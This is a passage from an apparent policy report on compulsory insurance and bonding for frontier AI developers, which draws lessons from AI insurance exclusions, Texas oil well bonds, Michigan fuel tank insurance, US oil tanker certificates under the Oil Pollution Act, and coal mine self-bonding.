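How much a developer's insurance would pay depends as much on exclusions as on policy limits. Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude acts resembling war, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers wrote these exclusions long before frontier AI, to avoid losses that would hit many customers at once, but they also rule out cover for several of the disasters that people most fear from AI. If criminals used a model to shut down a power grid, the developer might have no cover, however high its policy limit.

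### Silent cover and AI exclusions

Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which creates what insurers call silent exposure. If an accountancy firm's AI agent files a client's taxes incorrectly, for example, the firm's insurer will probably have to pay, because the firm's professional liability policy covers mistakes in its work and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. Yet the insurer may never have asked about the agent when it set the premium.

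*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from silent cover. In one survey, nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only a fifth of businesses described their own governance of autonomous agents as mature. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could lead to claims under thousands of policies at once. Silent cover pays victims but does not reward care, because the insurer has not looked at how the customer uses AI.

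Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked US state regulators for permission to remove AI-related damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Some of the exclusions took effect in January 2026. W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for errors and omissions policies and two other kinds of policy. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, it excludes any claim arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI. A policy with that clause would not cover a frontier developer's main business.

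Not every filing has changed a policy. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions, and finds that some losses are expressly insured, some are silently covered and others are excluded.

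In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Allen (2026) worries mainly that businesses will put off using AI because they cannot insure it. When insurers exclude AI harm from their policies, a developer that can pay for the harm itself also has more reason to be careful, but if it cannot pay, the victims bear the loss.

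The exclusions also cast doubt on the $20 billion figure. Airlines and nuclear operators can buy policies worth billions because insurers have decades of experience with them. Trout and colleagues, who include insurers, brokers and employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic, think that businesses using AI agents could have express cover worth billions by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on shared data and standards. If a law required every developer to carry $20 billion of insurance now, they probably couldn't find an insurer selling it.

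### How much inability to pay matters

Trout had earlier argued, as Weil does, that inability to pay was the main thing weakening developers' incentives. The 2025 analysis changed Trout's mind about the largest firms, partly because $20 billion is small beside the assets of most leading developers. Trout also objects that the standard model counts only what a firm owns today and leaves out its expected future profits and whatever its leaders want besides money.

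Trout doubts that Altman or Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. Trout thinks the race for a market that the companies' leaders believe will shape humanity's future influences them more. A developer in that race will pay for safety work that makes its product better, such as reducing false statements, but will neglect research on rare catastrophes because that research wins it few customers.

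The thought experiment rests only on intuition, and it concerns a pile of cash, not a premium that rises when a developer takes more risk. The point about future profits is stronger. Anthropic's shareholders could lose most of $1.5 trillion if the company collapsed, which is several times what its victims could collect. The valuation is therefore a better guide to how much the owners stand to lose than to how much victims would be paid.

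Weil starts instead from the size of the harm, which at its largest might run into trillions of dollars, far more than any developer's liquidation value. Even a developer with $200 billion could pay only a tenth of a $2 trillion loss.

Trout's $20 billion is a limit on insurance, not an estimate of harm, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The table shows how much $20 billion of cover would add to a developer's own assets, ignoring the premium.

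| Developer's assets | Harm | Share it can pay alone | Share it can pay with $20 billion of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 billion | 5% | 100% |
| $1 billion | $2 trillion | 0.05% | About 1% |
| $200 billion | $20 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $200 billion | $2 trillion | 10% | 11% |

Insurance on this scale could greatly change a small startup's incentives. For the richest developers it is either unnecessary or far too small, and Trout gives other reasons for requiring them to insure. A high valuation also doesn't fully answer Weil's argument, because it gives shareholders no reason to limit the damage from an accident that would destroy the company anyway.

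## Texas oil wells and compulsory bonds

The best direct evidence that a financial responsibility requirement changes firms' behavior comes from Texas, where a 2001 law made every oil and gas operator post financial security. In Shavell's theory, such a rule should drive out some of the operators with the least to lose. It should also make others more careful if the provider of the security monitors them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the law's effects.

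An operator has to plug a well that has stopped producing, because an unplugged well can contaminate groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt first, it leaves behind an orphan well, which the state may eventually plug. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* estimates the expected damage from one orphan well at about $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk to drinking water. That estimate relies on strong assumptions and on a survey of what Texan households would pay to avoid polluted water wells. Even so, many operators plainly could not have paid for much damage. A fifth had annual revenue below $27,000, and two-fifths had less than $87,000.

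### What the law required

The legislature passed the law in June 2001, and the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, began to enforce it in March 2002. A 1991 requirement had covered only some operators. Under the Texas Legislature's *Natural Resources Code*, the security can be a bond, a letter of credit or a cash deposit.

The size of the bond depends on how many wells the operator has. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*, an operator with 100 or more wells has to post $250,000. That is at most $2,500 a well, while plugging one costs $20,000 to $40,000.

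The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price of a bond depends on the operator's ability to pay for environmental damage and on its safety history. An operator with little money and a history of spills would therefore pay more, and might not find a surety willing to issue a bond.

In Texas, the state's claim on an insolvent operator's assets ranks ahead of secured debt. Operators therefore could not use secured loans to escape liability, a tactic Feess and Hege warn that firms will use.

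### Staggered renewals

Oil prices were changing at the same time as the law, so a simple comparison of Texas before and after 2002 could mislead. Boomhower got round this with the help of an administrative detail. Operators renew their licences once a year, and each had to post security at its first renewal after the rule took effect. The commission assigns the renewal month, and firms cannot alter it. An operator due in March 2002 therefore had to comply eleven months before one due in February 2003, though both faced the same oil price in any given month. Operators with different renewal months were otherwise alike: Boomhower found no significant difference between them in output or in the number of leases they ran. (A lease is the right to produce from a piece of land, and may include several wells.)

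This makes the evidence on departures and output strong. The evidence on pollution is weaker because it compares the years before and after the change. Boomhower checked the main results against Louisiana, where outcomes did not jump when Texas changed its law. The other oil and gas rules that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 were mostly procedural, such as one that let firms file for drilling permits electronically.

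### Who left the industry

About 10% of operators would have left in the year the law took effect even without it, and the law raised that share by five to seven percentage points. The table gives Boomhower's estimates of the share leaving in each year, counted from March to February, for operators that were already producing before 1997.

| Operators, by output | 2001 | 2002 (law takes effect) | 2003 |
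|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest operators left in large numbers and the largest hardly reacted, as the theory predicts. Departures among the smallest fifth had already risen from 10% in 2000 to 16.5% in 2001, perhaps because some operators left as soon as the law passed. The comparison with Louisiana gives a somewhat larger overall effect of 7.5 percentage points.

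Small operators that stayed also produced less. Among the smallest 80% of firms, output fell by about 5% when an operator had to post security at its renewal. Renewals in the three years before that one and the three years after had no measurable effect.

Most of the lost production went to larger firms. Among the smallest 60% of operators, 15.6% of leases changed hands in the year the law took effect, compared with 9% in the adjacent years. For their most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. The transfers clustered in the renewal month and the two months before it, which suggests that the law caused them.

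In Boomhower's model, a small operator has low fixed costs, which suits it to poor wells, while a larger one gets more out of a good well. But a small, judgment-proof operator ignores some of the damage it may do. It can therefore outbid larger firms for some good wells and keep running some poor ones that do not earn enough to cover their full cost to society. When the law made such operators account for more of the damage, larger firms took over good wells and some of the poor ones shut down.

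### Fewer abandoned wells

Before the law, small operators (the smallest 80%) that left the industry abandoned about 9 wells for every 100 leases they had run. Those that left after posting security abandoned about 3. The rate for large operators fell from 1.7 to 1.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Across the state, newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to about 3. If the law caused all of that fall, it prevented roughly $19 million of expected damage a year, using Boomhower's figure of $120,000 a well.

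These counts come from a 2014 list that leaves out wells the state had already plugged. The state had had more time to plug the earlier wells, so the omission probably makes the fall look smaller than it was. It would exaggerate the fall only if the state had plugged the later wells first, perhaps with money from the bonds, and Boomhower sees no reason to think it did.

Violations of water-protection rules fell by just under a quarter. Weighted by the number of leases each firm ran, violations fell by a third among small operators, while the American Economic Association reports no meaningful change among large ones. Well blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% once Boomhower allowed for the trend in Louisiana. About half of the blowout records do not reliably identify the operator, so it is unknown how much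 of that drop came from small firms.

Outcomes improved partly because the small operators with the worst records left. Some of the operators that stayed probably also took more care, since a surety would now look at their history, but the Texas results do not show how much each effect contributed.

The law also did not end the practice of leaving clean-up costs to others. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) studied transfers of wells across the United States. They found that wells earning little money are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue. Wells that change hands produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. If a bond is worth only a tenth of the plugging cost, an owner can still gain a lot from such a sale. A bond that small also pays for little of the plugging when a big company fails. The Texas Observer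 counted 31 companies, together worth more than $50 billion, that filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year of the pandemic, and many abandoned wells followed.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois

Research on underground fuel tanks comes closer to separating the effect of firms taking more care from the effect of bad firms leaving the market. It also tests whether the price of insurance has to reflect the risk.

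Since the late 1980s, federal rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them at petrol stations, to carry at least $1 million of cover per leak. An owner could buy private insurance or, in many states, join one of the petrol-tax funds that Boyd criticised. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up such funds, and owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, regardless of the tank's condition. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and owners there had to insure privately from July 1995.

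*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's base premiums ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a past leak added 10% to 20%.

These differences were large enough for precautions to save owners money. A double-walled tank that would not corrode cost up to $3,000 more than a basic single-walled one, but it saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums, while spending the money sooner would cost about $2,700. Under a flat fee, neither step reduced what the owner paid for coverage.

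| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, priced by risk | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues calculate that private insurance prevented more than 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

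That estimate may be too high, because Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so its leak rate had more room to fall. If the rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 per 100 sites. By that comparison, insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, still a large effect.

Owners with private insurance might also hide leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and an inspection would probably expose the leak when the owner closed or sold the site. The old fund may have distorted the earlier figures too. In 1992 it warned owners that it would stop taking claims after 90 days, although it then continued to take them (Michigan Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board, 2013). The warning gave owners a reason to look for leaks while the state would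 still pay.

Private insurance did not cause more petrol stations to close. The share of sites still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and these got rid of more of their old tanks than stations elsewhere did. That is good evidence that their owners took greater care. The other half came from sites that closed, because Michigan's leakiest sites closed sooner.

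Cost probably explains the contrast with the Texas drillers. Private insurance cost a station $1,000 to $3,000 a year, and its site had cost $100,000 or more to buy and develop. Few stations with sound tanks would close because of that premium, but a driller with revenue of $27,000 was much less able to afford a new expense.

Compulsory insurance is also less work for the regulator. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that agencies cannot afford to inspect every firm's precautions but can easily confirm that each firm is insured. They too found that insurance reduced leaks.

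Michigan's advisory board nevertheless concluded in 2013 that private insurance was not the best way to protect health and the environment, and recommended a new state programme. Six of its nine members came from oil companies or fuel trade groups, and the legislature had asked it to design a programme funded by the state's petroleum fee, so the recommendation is weak evidence against insurance.

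### From drillers to AI developers

Leaking wells and tanks harm neighbours who are not the firm's customers, as many AI accidents would. Trout argues that insurance has the most scope to reduce harm in such accidents, especially catastrophic ones. The Texas and Michigan results fit the argument about people who are not customers, but they do not test the claim about catastrophes.

Insuring fuel tanks was much easier than insuring frontier AI would be. Michigan's tanks leaked well over a thousand times a year in the early 1990s, so an underwriter could soon learn which kinds leaked, and a tank's age and construction are easy to check. If five frontier developers each ran a 1% yearly risk of a catastrophe, their insurers would see one about every twenty years, so they would learn almost nothing about which precautions work from the claims they received. Boomhower's methods would fail for the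 same reason, so a government might never find out whether its requirement had made AI safer.

Driving out small firms helped in Texas because the larger operators that took over their wells had better records. A requirement that closed small AI developers would also move business to the largest ones, but there is no comparable accident history to show that they are safer. Unlike a driller, which cannot move its wells, an AI developer could also avoid the rule by moving abroad.

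The law hardly affected the largest drillers, which could already pay for most of the damage they might do. The richest AI developers could likewise pay for most of the damage from a $20 billion accident, but for a $2 trillion one they are closer to the small drillers. A Texas bond changed how small operators behaved even though it covered only about a tenth of the cost of plugging a well. A bond for a tenth of $2 trillion would be $200 billion, ten times the most cover that Trout thinks a company can buy.

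## Oil tankers and compulsory insurance

A tanker that calls at a US port needs much fuller security than a Texas oil well. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed the year after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, holds owners and operators strictly liable for the clean-up costs and damages from a spill. It sets a cap that ordinarily limits what they owe, and requires proof that they can pay up to that cap.

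### The certificate

The proof is a certificate of financial responsibility, which the Coast Guard's National Pollution Funds Center issues. Under *Title 33* of the Code of Federal Regulations, almost every vessel over 300 gross tons needs one to use US waters. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, not its weight.) Any tank vessel over 100 gross tons also needs one, as does a vessel of any size that transfers US-bound oil at sea off the US coast. Congress added the smaller tankers in 2010, but the Coast Guard's rule on them (Federal Register, 2021) didn't take effect until January 2022.

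The operator applies at least 21 days in advance, pays a few hundred dollars in fees and receives a certificate that lasts up to three years. The Coast Guard publishes each certificate on its website, so nobody has to rely on a paper copy on board.

A ship without a certificate cannot trade. Customs officials withhold the clearance it needs to sail, and the Coast Guard may refuse it entry or detain it in port. The government can also seize the ship and keep it. These powers are easy to use because a tanker has to come into port to deliver its oil.

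### The amount for one tanker

The required amount depends on the ship's size and type. West P&I's *Trading to the USA*, a guide from a shipowners' mutual insurer, lists the limits that took effect in March 2023. For a tanker of more than 3,000 gross tons, the limit is the greater of $2,500 per gross ton and $21.5 million if it is double-hulled, or the greater of $4,000 per gross ton and $29.6 million if it is single-hulled.

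Take a double-hulled tanker of 60,000 gross tons, a common size for carrying crude oil.

- For oil, the amount is 60,000 × $2,500 = $150 million.
- For hazardous substances, a separate law adds 60,000 × $300 = $18 million, even if the ship carries none.
- The operator must therefore show $168 million.

If the ship spills only oil, its guarantor has to provide only the $150 million. A single-hulled tanker of the same size would need $240 million for oil, so the amount depends partly on how safely a ship is built. The crew, the route and the owner's accident record don't affect the amount, so two sister ships need the same security even if one of them has run aground three times. Any reward for careful sailing has to come through the price of the guarantee.

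An operator with several ships needs to cover only the one with the largest requirement. An operator with twenty of these tankers would therefore need to cover $168 million rather than $3.4 billion. This rule is reasonable if two large spills in quick succession are very unlikely, but it would be a poor one for a danger that could affect a whole fleet at once.

Sums fixed in a statute also lose value. The 1990 Act required the President to adjust the limits for inflation at least every three years, yet the original $1,200 per ton for large tankers was still in force in 2006, when inflation had cut its value by about a third. Congress then raised the limits itself. But the rules on security still used the old figures, and the Coast Guard did not correct them until October 2008, according to its rule in the Federal Register (2008). Until then, the owner of the 60,000-ton tanker could owe $114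 million for an oil spill but had to show security for only $72 million. The rules now tie the required security to the liability limit, so the two rise together.

### What counts as proof

PolicyRisk's *Financial responsibility* reproduces the statute, which lists insurance, surety bonds, guarantees, letters of credit and self-insurance as possible proof of financial responsibility. Shipowners have rarely used surety bonds. The Coast Guard dropped them from its list of standard methods in 2021, though an operator can still ask to use one.

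Up to four insurers may share a guarantee, each paying a percentage of every claim, but they may not arrange their cover in layers. A parent company can also give the guarantee, which lets victims claim against its assets without a change in the law on when parent companies are liable.

Self-insurance is a form of self-bonding, but the test is strict. The operator's working capital and net worth must each be at least the required amount, and the Coast Guard counts only assets in the United States but subtracts debts anywhere in the world. The operator must file audited accounts every year and report within five days if it falls below either amount. Unless its net worth is at least ten times the requirement, an officer must also swear halfway through the year that it still meets the test. A frontier developer with $200 billion on hand would pass such a test today, and would have to tell the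 regulator quickly if that changed.

### When the limit is lost

The security an owner must hold normally equals the owner's capped liability, but the owner can lose the cap. Under the U.S. Code, the cap does not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule caused the spill. Fault by an employee or contractor is usually enough. An owner also loses the cap by failing to report the spill, refusing to help with the clean-up or disobeying certain government orders without good cause.

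The guarantor's liability does not rise with the owner's. Suppose the 60,000-ton tanker causes $400 million of damage. If the cap applies, the guarantor pays $150 million and victims can claim the rest from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, a federal fund that has drawn most of its money from a tax on oil. If the owner loses the cap, the guarantor still pays $150 million, but the owner owes the other $250 million.

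The owner is strictly liable up to the cap, and liable above it only if at fault. This deters more than a cap with no exceptions would, if the owner has assets left to lose. Many tankers belong to companies that own nothing else, and after a bad spill the ship may be worth only scrap. Any further payment then depends on the owner's ordinary pollution insurance, and the insurer may have grounds to refuse to pay.

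### Suing the guarantor

Under an ordinary liability policy, the victim sues the policyholder and the insurer then reimburses the policyholder. The insurer may not pay if the policyholder lied on the application, missed a premium or broke a condition of the policy. Shipowners' mutual insurers also commonly require the owner to pay the victim first, which a bankrupt owner cannot do.

The Oil Pollution Act avoids this through direct action, the claimant's right to sue the guarantor without going through the shipowner. The guarantor can still argue that

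- the shipowner has a defence under the Act, such as an act of war;
- the claims exceed the amount of the guarantee;
- the claim does not arise under the pollution laws at all; or
- the shipowner caused the spill by wilful misconduct.

The insurer cannot use its disputes with the shipowner as a defence against people harmed by a spill. For example, it cannot reject a fisherman's claim for oil-soaked nets on the grounds that the shipowner left a premium unpaid or made a false statement about the ship's condition.

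The guarantor has to pay the victims and may get nothing back from the owner, so it has a strong reason to inspect a ship before giving the guarantee. The exception for wilful misconduct leaves a gap, because the guarantor does not have to pay in some of the worst cases. An AI statute that copied the exception would need to settle whether a developer that knowingly released a dangerous model had committed wilful misconduct.

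For offshore oil facilities, however, Congress has since 1996 allowed private claimants to sue the guarantor only if the responsible company is bankrupt or has failed to pay because it is insolvent.

### The refusal of 1994

Most of the world's shipowners insure their liabilities through mutual insurers called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. The clubs were the obvious guarantors under the 1990 Act, but they refused to take on that role.

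The Coast Guard (1994), in *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)*, gives the government's side of the dispute. The clubs had given guarantees under an international treaty for years, and had accepted both direct action and the loss of policy defences, but they objected to the scale of American liability. The US limits were higher and much easier to break, and state laws could also impose unlimited liability. The clubs and their main reinsurer, Lloyd's of London, feared that American courts would make guarantors pay without limit too. The Coast Guard replied that nothing in the Act supported this fear, since the Act expressly limits a guarantor's liability to the amount of its guarantee.

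The threat was serious because the clubs had a near-monopoly on cheap pollution cover. The industry warned that ships would not be able to get certificates and that the US oil trade would stop. The Coast Guard received more than 300 letters about its first proposal, some suggesting that it count club membership as an asset for self-insurance. The Coast Guard declined because this would not have assured victims of prompt payment, and it ordered self-propelled tankers to provide their proof by 28 December 1994.

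The gap in cover closed very late. That December, Maritime Reporter (1994) reported that the few certificates already issued had gone mostly to US-flagged ships, all relying on self-insurance or financial guarantees. Six days before the deadline, only two independent companies were ready to provide cover, according to The Royal Gazette's *Full steam ahead for Bermuda pair Shoreline and First Line*. The Coast Guard authorised Shoreline, a mutual, to issue guarantees of up to $395 million (UK P&I Club's *Circular 2/95*, 1995). First Line charged fixed premiums.

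First Line's guarantees cost little relative to the sums they covered. A tanker carrying heavy or crude oil paid 50 cents per ton a year, plus 25 to 40 cents per ton for each voyage, depending on the ship's age. A 60,000-ton tanker making ten voyages a year would have paid $180,000 to $270,000, or 0.2% to 0.3% of the $90 million guarantee it needed under the limits then in force. The charge per voyage also gave the owner a reason to make fewer voyages, whether or not First Line could observe how carefully the crew worked.

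The Royal Gazette reported that Shoreline had issued 1,928 guarantees by the end of 1996. Managers from three of the clubs helped set up a third company, SIGCo, which replaced First Line, though the UK P&I Club said in *Circular 11/96* (1996) that the clubs had not changed their position and would not become guarantors. The clubs still don't give these guarantees. A specialist does, and asks the ship's club for a letter confirming the ship's pollution cover.

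The episode is a good reason to doubt insurers who say that a requirement will make an industry uninsurable. The insurers in this case were bargaining over the law as well as describing the market, and tankers kept sailing. But the new guarantors, First Line and Shoreline, took on only a small part of the risk. According to UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution* (1998), they based their guarantees on "difference in conditions" insurance, which worked alongside the club's own cover. The club still paid for ordinary spills, and the guarantors were mainly exposed to cases where the club could refuse to pay the owner but they still had to pay the victim. Nobody yet insures the main risk from frontier AI the way the clubs insured oil spills, so a specialist guarantor for a developer would have to carry nearly all of it.

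### The international system

Most other seafaring countries follow the Civil Liability Convention, adopted in 1969 and largely replaced by a 1992 version. It too makes the shipowner strictly liable up to a limit that depends on tonnage. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or other security up to that limit, and victims can sue the insurer directly. The country where the ship is registered normally issues a certificate confirming the insurance, and other member countries accept it.

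The limits are lower than the American ones. The 60,000-ton tanker would need cover of about 39 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or roughly $55 million. An owner loses the protection of the limit only by causing the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result, so the limit still applies when the crew was merely careless.

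To make up for the low limits, member countries created compensation funds that pay once the shipowner's money runs out. The 1992 Fund brings the total for one spill to 203 million special drawing rights, about $280 million. Some countries also belong to a Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to 750 million, or about $1 billion. The United States stayed out of these treaties because joining would have meant overriding state laws, and because Congress wanted the spiller to bear most of the cost.

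The tanker *Prestige* broke up off north-western Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Spain's Supreme Court later put the damage at more than €1.4 billion. The limits at the time were lower than today's, and the Supplementary Fund did not yet exist.

| Layer | Amount | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's liability under the convention | €22.8 million | The owner's P&I club |
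| 1992 Fund | Up to €148.7 million | Oil importers in member countries |
| Loss above both | More than €1.2 billion | Mainly the Spanish government |

The convention's two layers covered about an eighth of the damage. Spain tried to recover more by suing under its own criminal and insurance law, and its courts held the club liable up to the $1 billion limit of the owner's policy. The club contested the award in England for years, arguing among other things that it owed nothing until the owner had paid. The convention's right of direct action against the insurer removes that defence, but only up to the shipowner's limit.

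### Levies and false certificates

The international funds raise their money by charging a flat amount per tonne to companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. An importer that charters only well-kept ships pays the same rate as one that hires the cheapest. Shipowners ordinarily contribute nothing. Boyd's complaint about petrol-tax funds also applies to this flat charge.

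The effect is largest for precautions that would make a spill smaller. When the 1992 Fund pays its maximum, the levy covers about four-fifths of the cost of a large spill from the 60,000-ton tanker. If better equipment cut the damage from 200 million special drawing rights to 40 million, the fund would save 160 million and the owner would save nothing. Since 2006, shipowners have voluntarily repaid the funds in some cases, but through their clubs, which spread the cost across careful and careless members.

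The other weakness is that insurance certificates can be unreliable. Since Western countries restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried it outside the usual insurance market, as others already did with Iranian and Venezuelan oil. Some have sailed with forged papers or with policies from insurers that could not pay for a large spill. Ro Marine, in Norway, issued insurance documents to such ships without a licence to sell insurance. The tanker *Pablo*, which had carried Iranian oil, exploded off Malaysia in 2023 while sailing without cargo, and no insurer came forward to deal with the wreck.

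A country that registers ships for a fee has little reason to investigate an insurer whose failure would harm another country's coast. If the insurance certificate proves worthless and the owner cannot pay, the 1992 Fund compensates victims in member countries from the first euro of loss. Victims are then no worse off, up to the Fund's limit, but oil importers who had nothing to do with the ship pay for an owner that bought no real insurance.

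The US system is harder to cheat, because the Coast Guard decides which guarantors to accept, reviews insurers every year and issues the certificates itself. But the Coast Guard can turn away only ships that seek entry, and a tanker passing along the coast on its way to another country can spill oil on the beaches without ever seeking it. A government that required insurance from frontier developers could likewise shut an uninsured developer out of its market, but it would still be exposed to harm from a model trained and run abroad.

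## Mines and clean-up bonds

Strip mining for coal is certain to damage the land, whereas a tanker may sail for decades without a spill. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires a coal company to restore the land it mines, and to post a bond for the cost before it starts digging.

The regulator, usually a state agency, sets the bond amount. Under the U.S. Code's *Performance bonds* section, the bond must be large enough to finish the restoration if the regulator has to take over the work. The estimate must therefore include costs the company would not face, such as bringing in another contractor's machinery. Kentucky's formula left out that cost, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress.

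The company gets the bond back in stages. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* lets the regulator release 60% of the bond once the company has filled the pit, regraded the land and controlled its drainage. The regulator releases more when plants are growing, but keeps enough to pay someone else to replant. It holds the remainder until the company has met every requirement and the plants have survived for five years, or ten in dry areas. A company that deposited $10 million in cash could get $6 million back after the earthmoving, which gives it a strong reason to do that work.

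Between July 2007 and June 2016, coal operators forfeited more than 450 bonds. GAO reports that, excluding states' pooled schemes, the money covered the restoration in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. Regulators did not yet know the cost in the remaining cases.

Water pollution caused some of the shortfalls. Regulators cannot approve a mine that they expect to pollute water in the long term, so the original bond never includes the cost of treating the water. If pollution appears late in a mine's life, the company may be unable to post a larger bond. Regulators may also ask too late for a larger bond to cover ordinary restoration. Utah's regulator reviewed one mine in 2014 and asked for another $195,000, but the operator had already gone bankrupt and never paid.

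### How self-bonding failed

The 1977 Act lets states accept a company's own promise in place of a surety bond or collateral. To self-bond, a company needs five years in business and must pass one of three financial tests:

- a credit rating of A or better;
- a tangible net worth of at least $10 million; or
- at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States.

A company that relies on its net worth or fixed assets must also keep its total liabilities at or below 2.5 times its net worth, and its current assets at or above 1.2 times its current liabilities. No company may self-bond for more than a quarter of its tangible US net worth. When the federal mining regulator wrote these tests in 1983, it wanted states to be able to apply them without hiring financial experts.

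The largest coal companies passed the test for self-bonding. Then demand for coal fell, and Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. They were three of the four largest coal companies in the United States and together had more than $2 billion of self-bonds, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Vows Changes to Mine Cleanup Program* (2016).

The tests relied on past accounts, so they gave states little warning. A subsidiary could also qualify on its own figures while its parent was in financial trouble, even though the parent's creditors might later draw on the subsidiary's assets. States often did not know how much a company had self-bonded in other states, so they could not tell whether it had exceeded the 25% limit.

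A company that stops qualifying for self-bonding has 90 days to post another kind of bond. If it doesn't, it must stop mining and start restoring the land. But by then it is short of money, and closing the mine cuts off its income. In 2015 Wyoming ordered Alpha to replace a $411 million self-bond, and Alpha went bankrupt without doing so. Wyoming let it continue mining with no valid bond, reasoning that a company was more likely to pay for restoration while its mine was working. In return for delaying enforcement, the state got a priority claim of $61 million if Alpha was liquidated, about 15% of the bond's value. Alpha replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order.

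By October 2017 all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were about to. A spokesman for the National Mining Association told Courthouse News that GAO had not cited any self-bonded company that failed to restore its land. That is fair about losses so far, but the states avoided losses because the companies survived bankruptcy. If a self-bonded company is liquidated without replacing its bond, the state must file a claim in the bankruptcy and may recover little or nothing.

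The association also warned that a ban would shift more risk to surety companies, which can fail too. Alabama held $760,000 of bonds from a surety that became insolvent, and the state had collected only $127,000 by May 2017. The Western Organization of Resource Councils, which represents landowners, replied in effect that surety bonds were cheap and that the companies still self-bonding had good enough credit to buy them (Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*). If the organization is right, a ban would cost sound companies little. Self-bonding saves the most money for companies that pass the official tests but that a surety would charge heavily or refuse.

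Self-bonding has declined without a ban. The same landowners' group counted 78% less of it in 2018 than in 2015, according to Wyoming Public Media (2018). In August 2016 the federal mining regulator advised states to accept no new self-bonds, but it later withdrew the advice. The 1983 tests were still in the federal rules in July 2026. GAO noted in February 2026 that Congress had not followed its advice to abolish self-bonding. In May 2026 three members of the House of Representatives introduced the *Coal Cleanup Taxpayer Protection Act of 2026*, which would end the practice and stop companies from pledging coal mines as collateral, since a mine is likely to lose value at the same time as its owner.

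A regulator that let rich AI developers rely on their own balance sheets, directly or through captive insurers, could end up in Wyoming's position. If it ordered a developer to stop work for no longer passing a financial test, it would also cut off the revenue that might pay the developer's victims.

### State bond pools

Six states, including West Virginia, Virginia and Kentucky, have pools that supplement coal companies' bonds. In most of these states, a company may post a bond for less than the full cost of restoration, often a set amount per acre. It also pays into a common fund, typically through a fee on each ton of coal. If the company fails, the state uses the company's bond first and then the fund.

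Suppose each mine costs $10 million to restore and its owner posts a $4 million bond. A fund of $30 million can cover the $6 million shortfall at five mines. That may be enough if each mine has a different owner and failures are rare. But if one company owns ten of the mines and goes bankrupt, the shortfall is $60 million and the fund can cover only half of it.

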